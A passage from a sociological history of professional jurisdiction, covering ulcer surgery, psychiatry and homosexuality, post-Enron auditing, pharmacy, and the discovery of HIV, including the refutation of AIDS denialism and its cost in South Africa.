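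Surgeons had already been losing ulcer work for twenty years before cimetidine. In *Time Trends in Peptic Ulcer Surgery in Sweden*, Gustavsson, Nyrén and Widman (1988) obtained exact figures from 42 hospitals serving 3.8 million people. The hospitals performed 2,452 planned ulcer operations in 1956, 1,552 in 1966, 1,134 in 1976 and 424 in 1986. The number had therefore fallen by more than half before the new drugs could have had much effect, though it fell much faster in the last decade, by 63 percent, than in either of the earlier ones. Emergency operations for perforation, in which the ulcer breaks through the wall of the gut, fell by only 30 percent over the thirty years. Gustavsson and colleagues concluded that ulcers had probably become somewhat rarer or milder, and that surgeons had also changed their minds about when to operate.

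Local figures likewise suggest that the drugs sped up an existing decline. *Peptic ulcer surgery during the H2-receptor antagonist era* reports that planned operations for duodenal ulcer in Helsinki fell from 15.5 to 6.7 per 100,000 people with the arrival of drugs like cimetidine in 1979. *Cimetidine and perforated peptic ulcer* (McKay and McArdle, 1982) reports that planned operations at one district hospital fell by 45 percent after cimetidine was introduced, while perforations fell by 10 percent.

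The discovery of the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* came too late to explain most of the decline in planned ulcer surgery. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, working in Perth, Australia, reported it in 1983 and 1984. In Rochester, Minnesota, the rate of ulcer surgery had already fallen from 49 per 100,000 people a year in the late 1950s to 6 in the early 1980s, according to *Trends in peptic ulcer surgery* (1988). Many doctors then took years to accept that the bacterium caused ulcers. In February 1994 a panel at the US National Institutes of Health concluded, in *Helicobacter pylori in peptic ulcer disease*, that infected ulcer patients needed antibiotics as well as acid-suppressing drugs. Munnangi and Sonnenberg (1997), in *Time Trends of Physician Visits and Treatment Patterns of Peptic-Ulcer Disease*, found that American doctors were prescribing antibiotics for only 5 percent of ulcers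 in 1995. Surgeons looking back in *Five Advances for Benign Foregut Surgery in the Last 50 Years* nevertheless credit the discovery with ending planned ulcer surgery by the early 1990s.

The discovery changed the theory of ulcers and made a lasting cure possible. Patients who stopped taking cimetidine had relapsed as quickly as if they had never had long-term treatment. In 1993 Enno Hentschel and colleagues in Vienna reported a trial in which some patients took antibiotics with an acid-suppressing drug. Ulcers returned within a year in 8 percent of them, compared with 86 percent of those who took the acid-suppressing drug and a placebo. Antibiotics probably contributed to the later decline of major ulcer surgery, though stronger acid-suppressing drugs were also spreading. *Trends and outcomes of hospitalizations for peptic ulcer disease* (2010) records that the share of American ulcer inpatients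 who had the vagus nerve cut fell from 5.7 to 1.7 percent between 1993 and 2006.

Surgeons lost most of the work of treating peptic ulcers, although no law stopped them from operating and they kept many of the emergencies. Huber, Megevand and colleagues (1998), in *Surgery of Gastroduodenal Ulcer*, counted about 36 emergency operations a year at Geneva's university hospital, with little change from 1972 to 1996. Routine patients went to gastroenterologists and family doctors. Medley (1984), in *Peptic Ulcer Disease*, a review for family physicians, recommended antacids and cimetidine for duodenal ulcers.

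Psychosomatic medicine lost its theory of ulcers, apparently starting before anyone knew about the bacterium. Levenstein writes in *The very model of a modern etiology* (2000) that research on the psychology of ulcers had plummeted since the early 1970s. Many infected people never develop an ulcer, so the bacterium cannot be the whole explanation either. Levenstein argues in *Stress and peptic ulcer* that stress probably acts together with it, perhaps by increasing stomach acid. That is a much smaller claim than Alexander's, and it gives a psychiatrist little reason to take charge of the patient.

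### Psychiatrists and homosexuality

Patients played little part in shifting responsibility for treating ulcers from one group of doctors to another, but gay men and lesbians made American psychiatrists reconsider whether homosexuality was an illness.

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual classified homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance" in 1952 and as a "sexual deviation" in 1968. Drescher (2015) explains in *Out of DSM* that psychiatrists had drawn their conclusions mainly from people who sought treatment. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the test results of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, and found no more sign of disturbance among the gay men. Alfred Kinsey's surveys had already suggested that homosexuality was much more common than psychiatrists believed. Most psychiatrists ignored this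 research for over a decade.

Activists made the objections to diagnosing homosexuality as a mental disorder harder to ignore. In 1969 patrons of the Stonewall Inn, a gay bar in New York, fought back against a police raid. Gay and lesbian activists disrupted the American Psychiatric Association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971, and the association responded by giving them places on panels. Frank Kameny and Barbara Gittings used theirs to explain the stigma the diagnosis caused. In 1972 the psychiatrist John Fryer joined them in disguise, as "Dr. H Anonymous", because he feared for his career if colleagues learned he was gay.

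Robert Spitzer, who chaired an American Psychiatric Association subcommittee on whether homosexuality should be classed as a mental disorder, looked for what mental disorders had in common. He concluded that nearly all of them regularly caused distress or impaired a person's ability to function, and that homosexuality did not. The association's board voted to remove homosexuality from its diagnostic manual on 15 December 1973, a date given in *The removal of pluto from the class of planets*. Psychoanalysts who objected petitioned for a referendum, and in 1974, 58 percent of the roughly 10,000 members who voted upheld the board's decision.

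Opponents of the change have often said that a vote cannot decide a scientific question. Drescher replies that the opponents had demanded the vote themselves, and that members voted on the board's decision rather than directly on the diagnosis. The second distinction is slight, since overturning the decision would have kept the diagnosis. A better reply is that the question was partly one of values, on which Freidson would have given laypeople an equal say. Hooker could test whether gay men were disturbed, but no test could show whether a condition without distress or impairment should count as a disorder. A fairer objection is that Spitzer's definition was new and arrived just when the association needed one. But Hooker's evidence was not new, so the protests explain the timing of the decision better than they explain the case for it.

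Psychiatrists gave up the work gradually. The association first replaced the old diagnosis with "sexual orientation disturbance", for people distressed by their attractions, and in 1980 replaced that with "ego-dystonic homosexuality". Drescher points out that the first replacement legitimised attempts to make patients heterosexual and presumably allowed insurers to pay for them. Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height were mentally ill too, and the association dropped the category in 1987.

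By then psychiatrists had lost the theory that homosexuality was an illness, which had been their main justification for trying to cure it. No legislature had taken away their legal rights, and they still treated gay patients for depression and other troubles and controlled the diagnostic manual. Activists had fought over the manual, and valued the psychiatric association's reversal, because employers, the armed forces and other institutions used psychiatric opinion to justify discrimination.

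### Auditors after Enron

In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the auditors of American public companies. A company needs an auditor's opinion on its accounts to sell securities to the American public. Before 2002 the profession had largely supervised this work itself. Its association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, wrote the auditing standards, and firms inspected one another. Gary Gensler, who later chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), called these relationships "too clubby" in remarks quoted in CPA Practice Advisor's *Twenty Years After SOX Was Signed Into Law*.

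The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little was left of the firm. WorldCom, another Andersen client, went bankrupt in July 2002. Shareholders lost about $67 billion in Enron and $180 billion in WorldCom, according to PCAOB's *Remarks to the Council of Institutional Investors Informal Accounting and Auditing Group*. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002.

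In a 2005 speech, *Sarbanes-Oxley and the Post-Enron Environment*, Daniel Goelzer, one of the PCAOB's first members, explained what had gone wrong. Many audit firms earned more from advising their clients than from auditing them, and had begun to treat the audit as a way to win consulting work. That gave them a reason to keep audit fees low, so they saved money by closely examining only the parts of a business that they judged risky, an approach that failed badly at WorldCom.

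Under the Act, auditors lost the right to sell many kinds of consulting to companies they audited, and they lost control of the standards for public-company audits. Congress had allowed the new board to leave the standards to a professional group, but the board decided to write them itself. Treasury & Risk's *The New Cop on the Beat* (2004) reported that the board's chief auditor, Doug Carmichael, said investors and the people who prepare companies' accounts would now take part alongside auditors. The board inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine auditors or bar them from auditing public companies.

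The profession kept its auditing work and gained more, because Congress now required auditors to report on whether a company's internal financial controls were effective. Much of the board's knowledge came from the profession. The board adopted the old standards as a temporary measure and hired experienced auditors as inspectors, although accountants could fill only two of its five seats. Auditors had mostly lost their freedom from supervision, and Goelzer thought the profession was in many ways stronger than before.

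Some critics want to undo part of the change. In 2026 a person who had served on the board for more than four years argued in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the board's inspectors cared too much about paperwork. The inspectors, who examined 930 audits at 232 firms in 2024, were finding more faults than before, while fewer companies were having to correct their accounts. Inspectors who focus on trivial faults could produce that pattern, but so could strict inspections that make auditors more careful. The article proposed moving the board's powers to the SEC or, failing that, asking a group of accountants to draft some of the standards, which would return to the profession a little of the authority it lost in 2002.

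### Pharmacists and the ready-made pill

Goelzer also complained that companies had come to see the audit opinion as a "standardized commodity" to buy as cheaply as possible. Once work becomes routine, a profession can lose it through delegation to cheaper workers, as librarians lost cataloguing to clerical staff. A profession can also lose work through commodification, in which its knowledge is built into a product that buyers can use without an expert. American pharmacists have lost work in both ways.

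In the early twentieth century, pharmacists commonly weighed and mixed the ingredients of a prescription by hand. Drug companies gradually took over this work by selling finished tablets and capsules in standard doses. By common estimates, pharmacists mixed about three-quarters of American prescriptions in the 1930s, about a quarter around 1950, and 1 percent by 1970. Patients got more consistent doses, and pharmacists had little use left for their skill at mixing.

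Pharmacists lost the task but kept the legal right to dispense medicines. A 1951 federal law restricted many drugs to prescription, which helped ensure that patients still had to come to pharmacists. But much of their remaining work was counting tablets and typing labels. Under the profession's 1952 code of ethics, pharmacists were not supposed to discuss a prescription's effects with the patient, because that was the physician's business. Pharmacies later delegated much of the counting to technicians, and by the early 2020s the United States had roughly 450,000 pharmacy technicians and 330,000 pharmacists.

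### Giving work away

Many pharmacists were glad to let technicians count the pills. From the 1960s, the profession's leaders wanted pharmacists to advise doctors and patients about drugs, and handing over the counting gave them time to do it. In 1990 Congress supported this role by requiring pharmacists to offer such advice to patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The sociologist Everett Hughes had observed that occupations often raise their standing by passing their "dirty work" to others.

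Large audit firms also chose to give up work after 2002. Goelzer reported that they had "fired" some of their riskier clients, and that some smaller companies were finding it hard to hire one of the four biggest firms. The firms presumably decided that the fees were not worth the risk of another scandal.

Freidson doubted that professions were declining, even when their members lost work or independence. In the 1980s some sociologists predicted that large organisations would reduce doctors to ordinary employees. Freidson answered that the profession was dividing into doctors who set standards and managed others, and doctors who had to follow those standards. An individual doctor might lose freedom while doctors as a group kept control. The PCAOB's inspectors fit this pattern only partly, because they are experienced auditors but answer to a board that auditors do not control. Pharmacists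 fit it better, since state laws have generally required a pharmacist to check what technicians prepare.

A profession's authority is less secure over work it supervises than over work only its members can do. In 2011 Alex Adams, Steven Martin and Samuel Stolpe reviewed eleven studies in which technicians checked prescriptions that other technicians had filled, and found the technicians about as accurate as pharmacists. If that holds generally, pharmacists do this checking because the law requires it, not because they are better at it, and legislators can change the law. Some states already let technicians make the final check in certain settings.

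A profession is also unlikely to supervise its old work if another licensed group has taken it over. Gastroenterologists and family doctors did not need a surgeon's permission to prescribe cimetidine. As ulcer operations became rarer, surgeons got less practice at them. By 1986 the Swedish surgeons who still performed planned ulcer operations averaged 2.3 a year, and Gustavsson and colleagues suggested sending the remaining patients to a few specialised centres.

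## HIV: finding the cause and deciding who could speak for the disease

AIDS at first belonged to no profession, unlike ulcers, which surgeons had treated for generations before losing most of the work. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US federal agency that tracks outbreaks, published the first account of AIDS on 5 June 1981. CDC's *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (1981) described five young gay men treated at three Los Angeles hospitals for a lung infection that almost never strikes people with healthy immune systems. Two of them had died. According to CDC's *First Report of AIDS* (2001), the editors of CDC's weekly bulletin had sent the draft to the agency's experts on parasites and on sexually transmitted diseases. They chose the parasite experts because biologists then classed *Pneumocystis* as a parasite, and presumably chose the others because the patients were gay.

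The CDC set up a task force three days later. By the end of the year it had heard of 270 cases, and 121 of the patients had died, according to a timeline from the Georgia Department of Public Health. Epidemiologists, who study which people get a disease and why, offered the first explanations. Within four years virologists had largely displaced them, and gay organisations had won a say that patients had rarely had before.

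### What epidemiologists worked out without a virus

Gerald Oppenheimer, a historian of public health, describes the investigation in a chapter of *AIDS* (Fee and Fox, 1988), and he revised the chapter for a second collection, also called *AIDS* (Fee and Fox, 1991). Because nobody knew the cause, the task force first defined a case as a person under 60 who had either Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer, or a life-threatening infection of the kind that exploits weak immunity, and who had no known reason to be vulnerable. Investigators then checked whether the illness was new. They searched tumour registries for earlier cancers and reviewed requests for pentamidine, a drug that treated the pneumonia and that only the CDC supplied. They found no earlier outbreak in either.

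The task force also surveyed 420 men at clinics for sexually transmitted diseases in San Francisco, New York and Atlanta. The 35 men who had the disease reported a median of 87 sexual partners in the past year, and many used nitrites ("poppers"), drugs that some people inhale during sex. But 86 percent of all the gay and bisexual men in the survey had used nitrites in the previous five years, compared with 15 percent of the heterosexual men. Nitrite use was so common among healthy gay men that it could not easily explain why others fell ill.

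Researchers used case-control studies to separate the possible causes. These studies compare people who have a disease with similar people who do not, and look for differences in their pasts. James Goedert and colleagues compared two men with Kaposi's sarcoma with fifteen healthy volunteers, far too few people to draw a conclusion. In New York, Michael Marmor and colleagues interviewed 20 men with Kaposi's sarcoma and 40 gay men of similar age and race without it. Nitrite use and number of sexual partners were each independently associated with the cancer. However, all the controls came from one Manhattan doctor's practice, and a third of the men invited to take part refused.

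The CDC's own study, which began in October 1981, was better designed. Harold Jaffe and colleagues compared 50 patients with 120 gay men of similar age and race from the same cities, some from private practices and some from clinics. The patients had a median of 61 partners a year, against 27 for the clinic controls and 25 for the private ones. They were also more likely to have had syphilis and to have visited bathhouses, but nitrites were not a significant factor. The number of partners was the most consistent finding. It suggested an infection but did not prove one, because men with many partners differed from other men in several ways.

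### The lifestyle explanation

In December 1981, David Durack proposed in a *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial that one viral infection after another had worn down the immune systems of gay men with many partners, and that a drug such as nitrites might complete the damage in those with a genetic weakness. Durack recognized that the main difficulty was explaining why the disease had appeared only now, since homosexuality was as old as history and the virus he had in mind, cytomegalovirus, was presumably not new either. He needed the drug to explain the timing.

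The lifestyle explanation was an odd theory for physicians to like. Abbott had suggested that medicine prefers to blame a disease on a single microbe, because doctors associate germs with medicine's greatest successes and with simple remedies. Oppenheimer traces the appeal of the lifestyle explanation partly to the CDC's recent history. The agency had just finished a study of hepatitis B with gay clinics, which had made its staff very aware of the sexual habits of the clinics' patients. Critics had also accused it of settling too early on a microbe when it investigated legionnaires' disease in 1976.

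Doctors also got a misleading picture of who was sick because they were more likely to notice some patients than others. When doctors discovered the syndrome, New York probably had at least as many cases of the pneumonia among people who injected drugs as among gay men. But many gay patients had private physicians or reached teaching hospitals, where doctors wrote up unusual cases for journals, while drug users often died without attracting much notice. In early 1982 some researchers called the condition "gay-related immune deficiency", although the CDC had reported heterosexual patients in August 1981. By June 1982, 22 percent of the known patients were heterosexual, and most of those injected drugs.

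Hardly anyone wanted to study AIDS among drug users. The National Institute on Drug Abuse had epidemiologists who knew how to work with drug users, but its leaders regarded AIDS as a disease like any other and left the research to other agencies. The CDC had little experience with drug users and also avoided them. Occupations do not always compete for a new problem, and they may be especially slow to claim one when the people affected have little money or standing.

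The lifestyle explanation also carried a moral judgement. Marmor's paper used the word "promiscuity" six times. Two members of a gay physicians' organisation wrote to the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) that the word did not belong in scientific writing and would discourage patients from speaking frankly to their doctors. Oppenheimer argues that using the word confused the cause of the disease with blame for it, much as Gusfield thought researchers had done with drunken driving.

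### A disease that behaved like hepatitis B

Some evidence that AIDS was infectious came from tracing patients' sexual contacts. In June 1982 the CDC reported sexual links among patients in Los Angeles, and by 1984 investigators had extended the network to 40 men in 10 cities. The National Library of Medicine notes that many people in 1982 saw the links as important evidence for a transmissible agent, although critics later objected to the central place the study gave one man, "patient 0". The investigators had assumed that people fell ill within about a year of infection. Later research put the usual delay at seven to eleven years, so many of the contacts they traced probably had nothing to do with how the men became infected.

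Cases outside the gay community were stronger evidence. In July 1982 the CDC described more than thirty Haitian immigrants with the syndrome, and none of those interviewed reported sex with men. A week later it described three haemophiliacs with the pneumonia. Haemophiliacs lack a protein that makes blood clot, and they replaced it with a concentrate made from the plasma of thousands of donors. Filtering removed bacteria from the concentrate but could let viruses through. In December the CDC reported the case of a 20-month-old child who had received several transfusions, including one from a man who later developed AIDS. Neither the child nor the haemophiliacs had lived the way Durack described.

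On 4 March 1983 the Public Health Service pointed out that the new disease had the same distribution as hepatitis B, which spreads through sex and blood. Officials could therefore borrow existing hepatitis advice. They told people to avoid sex with anyone who had AIDS, asked members of high-risk groups not to give blood and called for a way to screen donations. Epidemiologists had thus identified the main routes of transmission and advised people how to block them before anyone had published evidence of the virus.

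At a meeting in January 1983, CDC staff urged blood banks to question donors and to test blood for signs of past hepatitis B, which most AIDS patients had, but they could not make the banks comply. Many blood bankers replied that a handful of suspected cases among millions of transfusions did not justify the expense or the loss of donors. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the federal government, later estimated that more than 12,000 transfusion recipients and over half of the country's 16,000 haemophiliacs caught the virus before a test for the virus itself became available. Many were infected before the meeting, so better screening could have protected only some of them.

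The March report named four groups at high risk: gay men with multiple partners, people who injected drugs, recent Haitian immigrants and haemophiliacs. It said that many people in each group probably faced little danger, but gave no way to tell who they were. The public and many scientists treated everyone in a group as a possible carrier. Haitian doctors in the United States objected strongly to the label, and the CDC dropped Haitians from its list in 1985.

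### Gay organisations and their advice

In early 1982, activists founded Gay Men's Health Crisis in New York and a similar organisation in San Francisco. The groups cared for the sick, spread information and pressed governments for money, but at first took no position on the cause of the disease. Individual gay men argued about it a great deal. In late 1982 the *New York Native*, a gay newspaper, printed opposing articles side by side. Peter Seitzman, who led an association of gay doctors, thought a new virus was almost certainly responsible. Michael Callen and Richard Berkowitz, who both had AIDS, blamed repeated infections and called for an end to "urban male promiscuity".

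Callen and Berkowitz were patients of Joseph Sonnabend, a Greenwich Village doctor who had seen many of the early cases. Sonnabend feared that talk of a contagious agent would bring discrimination against gay men, and he suspected that different groups might have different diseases. When he and two colleagues set out this theory in *JAMA* in May 1983, they admitted they could not explain the cases among Haitians and haemophiliacs.

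Their theory was wrong, but it led to good advice. That same month Callen and Berkowitz, with Sonnabend's help, published a booklet called *How to Have Sex in an Epidemic*, which recommended condoms. They wanted to block cytomegalovirus in semen, but condoms can also block HIV. New York's health board had similarly protected the water by accident in 1866, when it was mostly trying to remove smells.

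Other gay writers rejected any attempt by doctors to tell them how to live. Michael Lynch did not need to know what caused AIDS to argue in a Canadian gay newspaper that gay men were handing the power to define them back to the medical profession, less than a decade after psychiatrists had given it up.

### The virus

Only a few laboratories were equipped to find the cause, which was a retrovirus. A retrovirus carries its genes as RNA and uses an enzyme called reverse transcriptase to copy them into DNA inside the cell it infects. Scientists discovered the first one known to cause disease in people only around 1980. Robert Gallo of the National Cancer Institute, who shared the credit for finding it, named it HTLV and linked it to a rare leukaemia. HTLV infects helper T cells, white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. AIDS patients had very few of these cells, so Gallo looked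 for HTLV or a close relative in people with AIDS.

A group in Paris looked for a virus earlier in the illness. Its physicians reasoned that patients close to death would have few T cells left for a virus to live in, so they took lymph tissue from a gay man who had swollen glands but not yet AIDS. Françoise Barré-Sinoussi, Luc Montagnier and colleagues at the Pasteur Institute grew T cells from the tissue and found reverse transcriptase. The enzyme's activity rose and then fell because the cells were dying, and the researchers kept the virus alive by adding fresh cells. HTLV makes T cells multiply, so a virus that killed them was probably something different. The team published its results in *Science* in May 1983, but few people noticed, partly because the abstract, which Gallo had offered to write, presented the virus as similar to HTLV.

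On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced at a press conference that Gallo had found the probable cause. His four papers appeared in *Science* the following month. He called the virus HTLV-III. It later proved almost identical to the virus in a sample that Montagnier had sent him, which had apparently contaminated his cultures. The French and American governments agreed in 1987 to share the royalties from the blood test. By then an international committee had renamed the virus HIV, for human immunodeficiency virus.

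Gallo's team had isolated the virus from 18 of 21 patients with early signs of the illness, but from only 23 of 64 adults with AIDS. They found it in none of 115 healthy heterosexual donors and in one of 22 healthy gay men, who developed AIDS within six months. Antibodies to the virus, the proteins the body makes in response to an infection, were much easier to detect. They turned up in 88 percent of the AIDS patients tested and in fewer than 1 percent of heterosexuals. Jay Levy in San Francisco soon found a similar virus in about half of his AIDS patients.

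These results established a strong association, and the virus's ability to kill helper T cells in the laboratory made a causal link plausible. But the results did not rule out that HIV, like the pneumonia, was an infection people caught because their immunity had already failed. Only one man was known to have had the virus before he fell ill. Gallo acknowledged ten years later that he could not have excluded this explanation when he published, though he had found the evidence overwhelming.

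Frozen blood samples helped show that HIV had spread before the epidemic of illness. Cladd Stevens and colleagues at the New York Blood Center had samples from 212 gay men who had taken part in hepatitis research since the late 1970s. Antibodies to HIV were present in 6.6 percent of the men in 1978–79 and in 48 percent by 1984. The most demanding of Koch's postulates requires showing that the microbe produces the disease in a new host, which researchers could not ethically do by experiment in people. Oppenheimer adds that studies matching transfusion patients with their donors increasingly met this requirement.

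Scientists began to treat the virus as the cause of AIDS before all of this evidence was in. In 1984 only 2 of 59 articles in seven leading journals that cited Gallo's main paper stated outright that the virus caused AIDS. In 1986, 49 of 79 did, and most of them cited no later research in support. This growing certainty may have come from evidence the articles did not cite, rather than from repetition of the claim, since many scientists had by then seen the results of the blood test.

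### What changed once the virus had a name

The US government licensed the antibody test in March 1985. Blood banks could then screen donations, and doctors could identify people who carried the virus but felt well. The test also changed the definition of AIDS. The 1982 definition had depended on the presence of certain diseases with no other explanation. In 1987 the CDC added dementia and severe weight loss for patients who tested positive, and it accepted some diagnoses without a biopsy. About 12 percent of the cases doctors diagnosed in the next four months qualified only under the new rules.

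Research funding grew after scientists identified the virus, though the growing number of deaths would have increased it anyway. The National Institutes of Health spent about $3 million on AIDS in 1982, $64 million in 1985 and $261 million in 1987. In 1983, about a quarter of scientific publications on AIDS discussed its cause, and only 2 percent dealt with the virus. By 1986, 5 percent discussed the cause and 37 percent dealt with the virus. Virologists and immunologists could now treat AIDS as a problem for drugs and vaccines, and interest in other contributing causes faded.

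Epidemiologists still counted cases and followed groups of infected people over time, but they now had to defend even that work. To estimate how many Americans had HIV, the CDC tested blood from selected hospitals and clinics. A committee of the National Research Council, advised by statisticians and demographers, complained that samples chosen for convenience could not give reliable national figures. Social scientists preferred a survey of randomly chosen households. CDC staff said too many people would refuse, but about 85 percent of eligible households took part in trials near Pittsburgh and in Dallas. The people who refused might have been those most likely to be infected, though. Oppenheimer thinks the CDC was also protecting its "territory", because it employed very few people who knew how to run such a survey.

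Gay organisations gained influence over what governments did about AIDS, even as they lost some influence over how the disease was explained. Officials needed their help to reach the men at greatest risk. San Francisco paid largely gay organisations to provide counselling and care, but the Australian state of Queensland refused to work with gay groups at all. Dennis Altman, in another chapter of Fee and Fox, observes that even the conservative Reagan administration had more contact with gay organisations than any earlier administration.

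Gay groups and officials disagreed mainly about who should have to take the new test. A person who tested positive could lose his job or his insurance, and doctors could do little to help him. The groups argued that compulsory testing would drive people away from clinics, and Surgeon General C. Everett Koop, a conservative, agreed. Virologists could say how accurate the test was, but they had no special authority on whether an employer should see the result.

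### What the cause left open

At the 1984 press conference, Heckler predicted that a vaccine would be ready for testing within two years. In the decades that followed, no HIV vaccine worked well enough to license. The first drug, zidovudine (AZT), went on sale in 1987, but its benefits usually faded as the virus became resistant. Drug combinations that could suppress HIV long-term arrived only in 1996. As with cholera, once the cause was known, officials had a test long before doctors had a dependable treatment.

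Scientists also did not fully understand how HIV caused disease, so a serious critic had many gaps to point to. They did not know why most infected people stayed well for years, or why some fell ill much sooner than others. Early methods found the virus in too few T cells to account for the loss of so many. Montagnier himself suggested that other infections might help HIV cause disease.

### Duesberg's objection

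Peter Duesberg, a virologist at the University of California, Berkeley, was a leading expert on retroviruses and a member of the National Academy of Sciences. In 1987 he argued in *Cancer Research* that HIV was harmless. He wrote that a virus that infects so few cells should not be able to destroy the immune system, and that antibodies usually mean the body has an infection under control. Retroviruses also do not normally kill the cells they live in, since they need those cells to reproduce.

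Duesberg's second argument came from epidemiology. *AIDS Epidemiology* (Duesberg, 1991) described the syndrome as 25 unrelated diseases that scientists had tied to HIV through correlations. Once the definition relied on a positive test, a patient with the same pneumonia but no HIV did not count as having AIDS, so the correlation was bound to look nearly perfect. He also thought that a new infection should have spread through the whole population, but American AIDS remained mostly in the original risk groups, and Kaposi's sarcoma mostly in gay men.

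The hardest part of the case against HIV to answer was that people with the virus had usually had other exposures that might damage immunity. Many gay patients had used drugs, addicts had injected them, and haemophiliacs had received foreign proteins from thousands of donors. HIV might be only a marker for these exposures. The Scientist's *A Controversy That Will Not Die* reports that by 1992 Duesberg was attributing virtually all American AIDS cases to recreational drugs and to the drugs doctors prescribed against HIV.

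Researchers could test this by comparing people with the same exposures, some with HIV and some without. Martin Schechter and colleagues in Vancouver followed 715 gay men. All 136 cases of AIDS occurred among the 365 men with HIV. Many of the 350 men without HIV had also used nitrites and other drugs, but none developed AIDS. Michael Ascher and colleagues found the same pattern in San Francisco.

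Haemophiliacs provided an even better comparison, because whether a man caught HIV depended largely on which batches of clotting factor he had received. Sarah Darby and colleagues studied more than 6,000 British haemophiliacs, about 1,200 of whom had caught the virus. Among men with severe haemophilia, the annual death rate was 8 per 1,000 before 1985. It stayed at 8 among uninfected men but reached 81 per 1,000 by 1991–92 among infected men. At all levels of severity combined, 403 infected men died between 1985 and 1992, compared with about 60 expected at the death rate of uninfected men. Men with severe haemophilia generally needed more clotting factor, but the death rate rose just as sharply in infected men with milder haemophilia.

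Most transfusion patients had been in hospital for ordinary reasons. Elizabeth Donegan and colleagues tested stored samples from about 200,000 donations made just before screening began, and traced 124 patients who had received blood with HIV antibodies. Of these, 111 had caught the virus. A CDC team led by John Ward estimated that about half of infected transfusion patients developed AIDS within seven years. Patients tended to fall ill sooner if their donor had also fallen ill sooner, which is hard to explain if the transfusion itself caused the damage.

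Other discoveries answered the biological objections. In 1993 researchers found large amounts of HIV in the lymph nodes of people who still felt well and had little of it in their blood. The next year Yuan Chang and Patrick Moore discovered that Kaposi's sarcoma involves a second virus, a herpesvirus common among gay men. This explains why haemophiliacs seldom got the cancer. Duesberg was right that immune failure can occur without HIV, but when CDC researchers searched the records of some 230,000 reported AIDS cases, they found only a few dozen such patients. In *The AIDS Heresies*, Harris used Venn diagrams to separate features unique to AIDS from those that are not.

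Combinations of antiviral drugs came into wide use in 1996, and the death rate from HIV in the United States fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997. If antiviral drugs were causing AIDS, the combinations should have made the epidemic worse.

In 1994 *Science* examined Duesberg's views at length and rejected them, according to The Scientist. He also addressed the public in a book, *Inventing the AIDS Virus*. The New York Review of Books notes that it went through three publishers and five editors, and that the publisher who finally issued it said Duesberg was probably right. Journals later became less tolerant of such arguments. *Frontiers in Public Health* accepted an article by Goodson (2014) defending dissent about the cause of AIDS, moved it to its opinion section after complaints, and retracted it in 2019.

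### South Africa under Mbeki

Thabo Mbeki became president of South Africa in 1999, when at least roughly one in eight adults had HIV. He read Duesberg and other dissenters, and that year he told parliament that AZT was dangerously toxic. In 2000 he appointed an advisory panel of mainstream scientists and dissenters, including Duesberg. More than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed a declaration in *Nature* that the evidence for HIV as the cause of AIDS was clear. A few days later, Mbeki opened the international AIDS conference in Durban with a speech about poverty, in which he said that one virus could not be blamed for everything.

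Some of his concerns were reasonable. Poverty does make people more vulnerable to disease, AZT has serious side effects, and foreign companies charged more than the country could afford for most patients. South Africans also had good reason to distrust experts who had served apartheid. But none of this was evidence that HIV did not cause AIDS, and price does not explain the government's reluctance to use nevirapine. A single dose for the mother and one for the baby greatly reduced the risk of infection at birth, and in 2000 the manufacturer offered the drug free for five years. The government limited it to a few pilot sites.

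South African doctors had nearly everything that usually supports a profession's claim to authority: licences, training, a test, an accepted cause and a treatment that worked. But most patients relied on public hospitals, where the government decided which drugs doctors could give. In Mpumalanga province, the superintendent of one hospital lost his post after he let a charity give antiretroviral drugs to rape victims there.

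The Treatment Action Campaign, an organisation of patients and their supporters, took the government to court with the help of doctors. In July 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to make nevirapine available in public hospitals where doctors thought it appropriate. The judges based their decision on the constitutional right to health care and did not have to rule on Mbeki's doubts. The cabinet approved a national treatment programme in 2003, but the health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, continued to recommend garlic and beetroot.

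Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that more than 330,000 people died between 2000 and 2005 because the government did not introduce a feasible treatment programme in time, and that 35,000 babies were born with HIV infections that could have been prevented. Times Higher Education's *Unconventional thinkers or recklessly dangerous minds?* gives a similar figure of 340,000 deaths.

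These estimates depend on how many people South Africa could have treated. Chigwedere and colleagues assumed that treatment could have reached 5 percent of the people who needed it in 2000 and 50 percent by 2005, whereas it reached about 23 percent. They also assumed that treatment gave each patient an average of 6.7 more years of life. The 50 percent target seems realistic, since Botswana was treating 85 percent by 2005 and Namibia 71 percent, although both countries had far fewer patients to find and treat. The calculation attributes the whole shortfall to government policy, which probably overstates Mbeki's part, since some clinics would have lacked staff under any president. But it omits people who caught HIV from partners whom treatment would have made less infectious.

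Nicoli Nattrass, an economist in Cape Town, instead compared the Western Cape with the rest of South Africa. The province had begun giving drugs to pregnant women in 1999, against national policy, and it expanded treatment sooner. She estimated that if the national government had matched the province's pace, it could have prevented about 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007. The Western Cape was richer and had better hospitals than most provinces, so some of that difference would have remained even if Mbeki had accepted that HIV causes AIDS.

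## HIV: who ran the trials and who treated the patients

The drugs that South African doctors wanted in 2000 came out of clinical trials that began in the United States in the mid-1980s. Most of the American patients who fought over those trials accepted that HIV caused AIDS, but they disagreed with researchers about who should be able to take an untested drug and how much proof the government should demand before approving it.

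### The AZT trial

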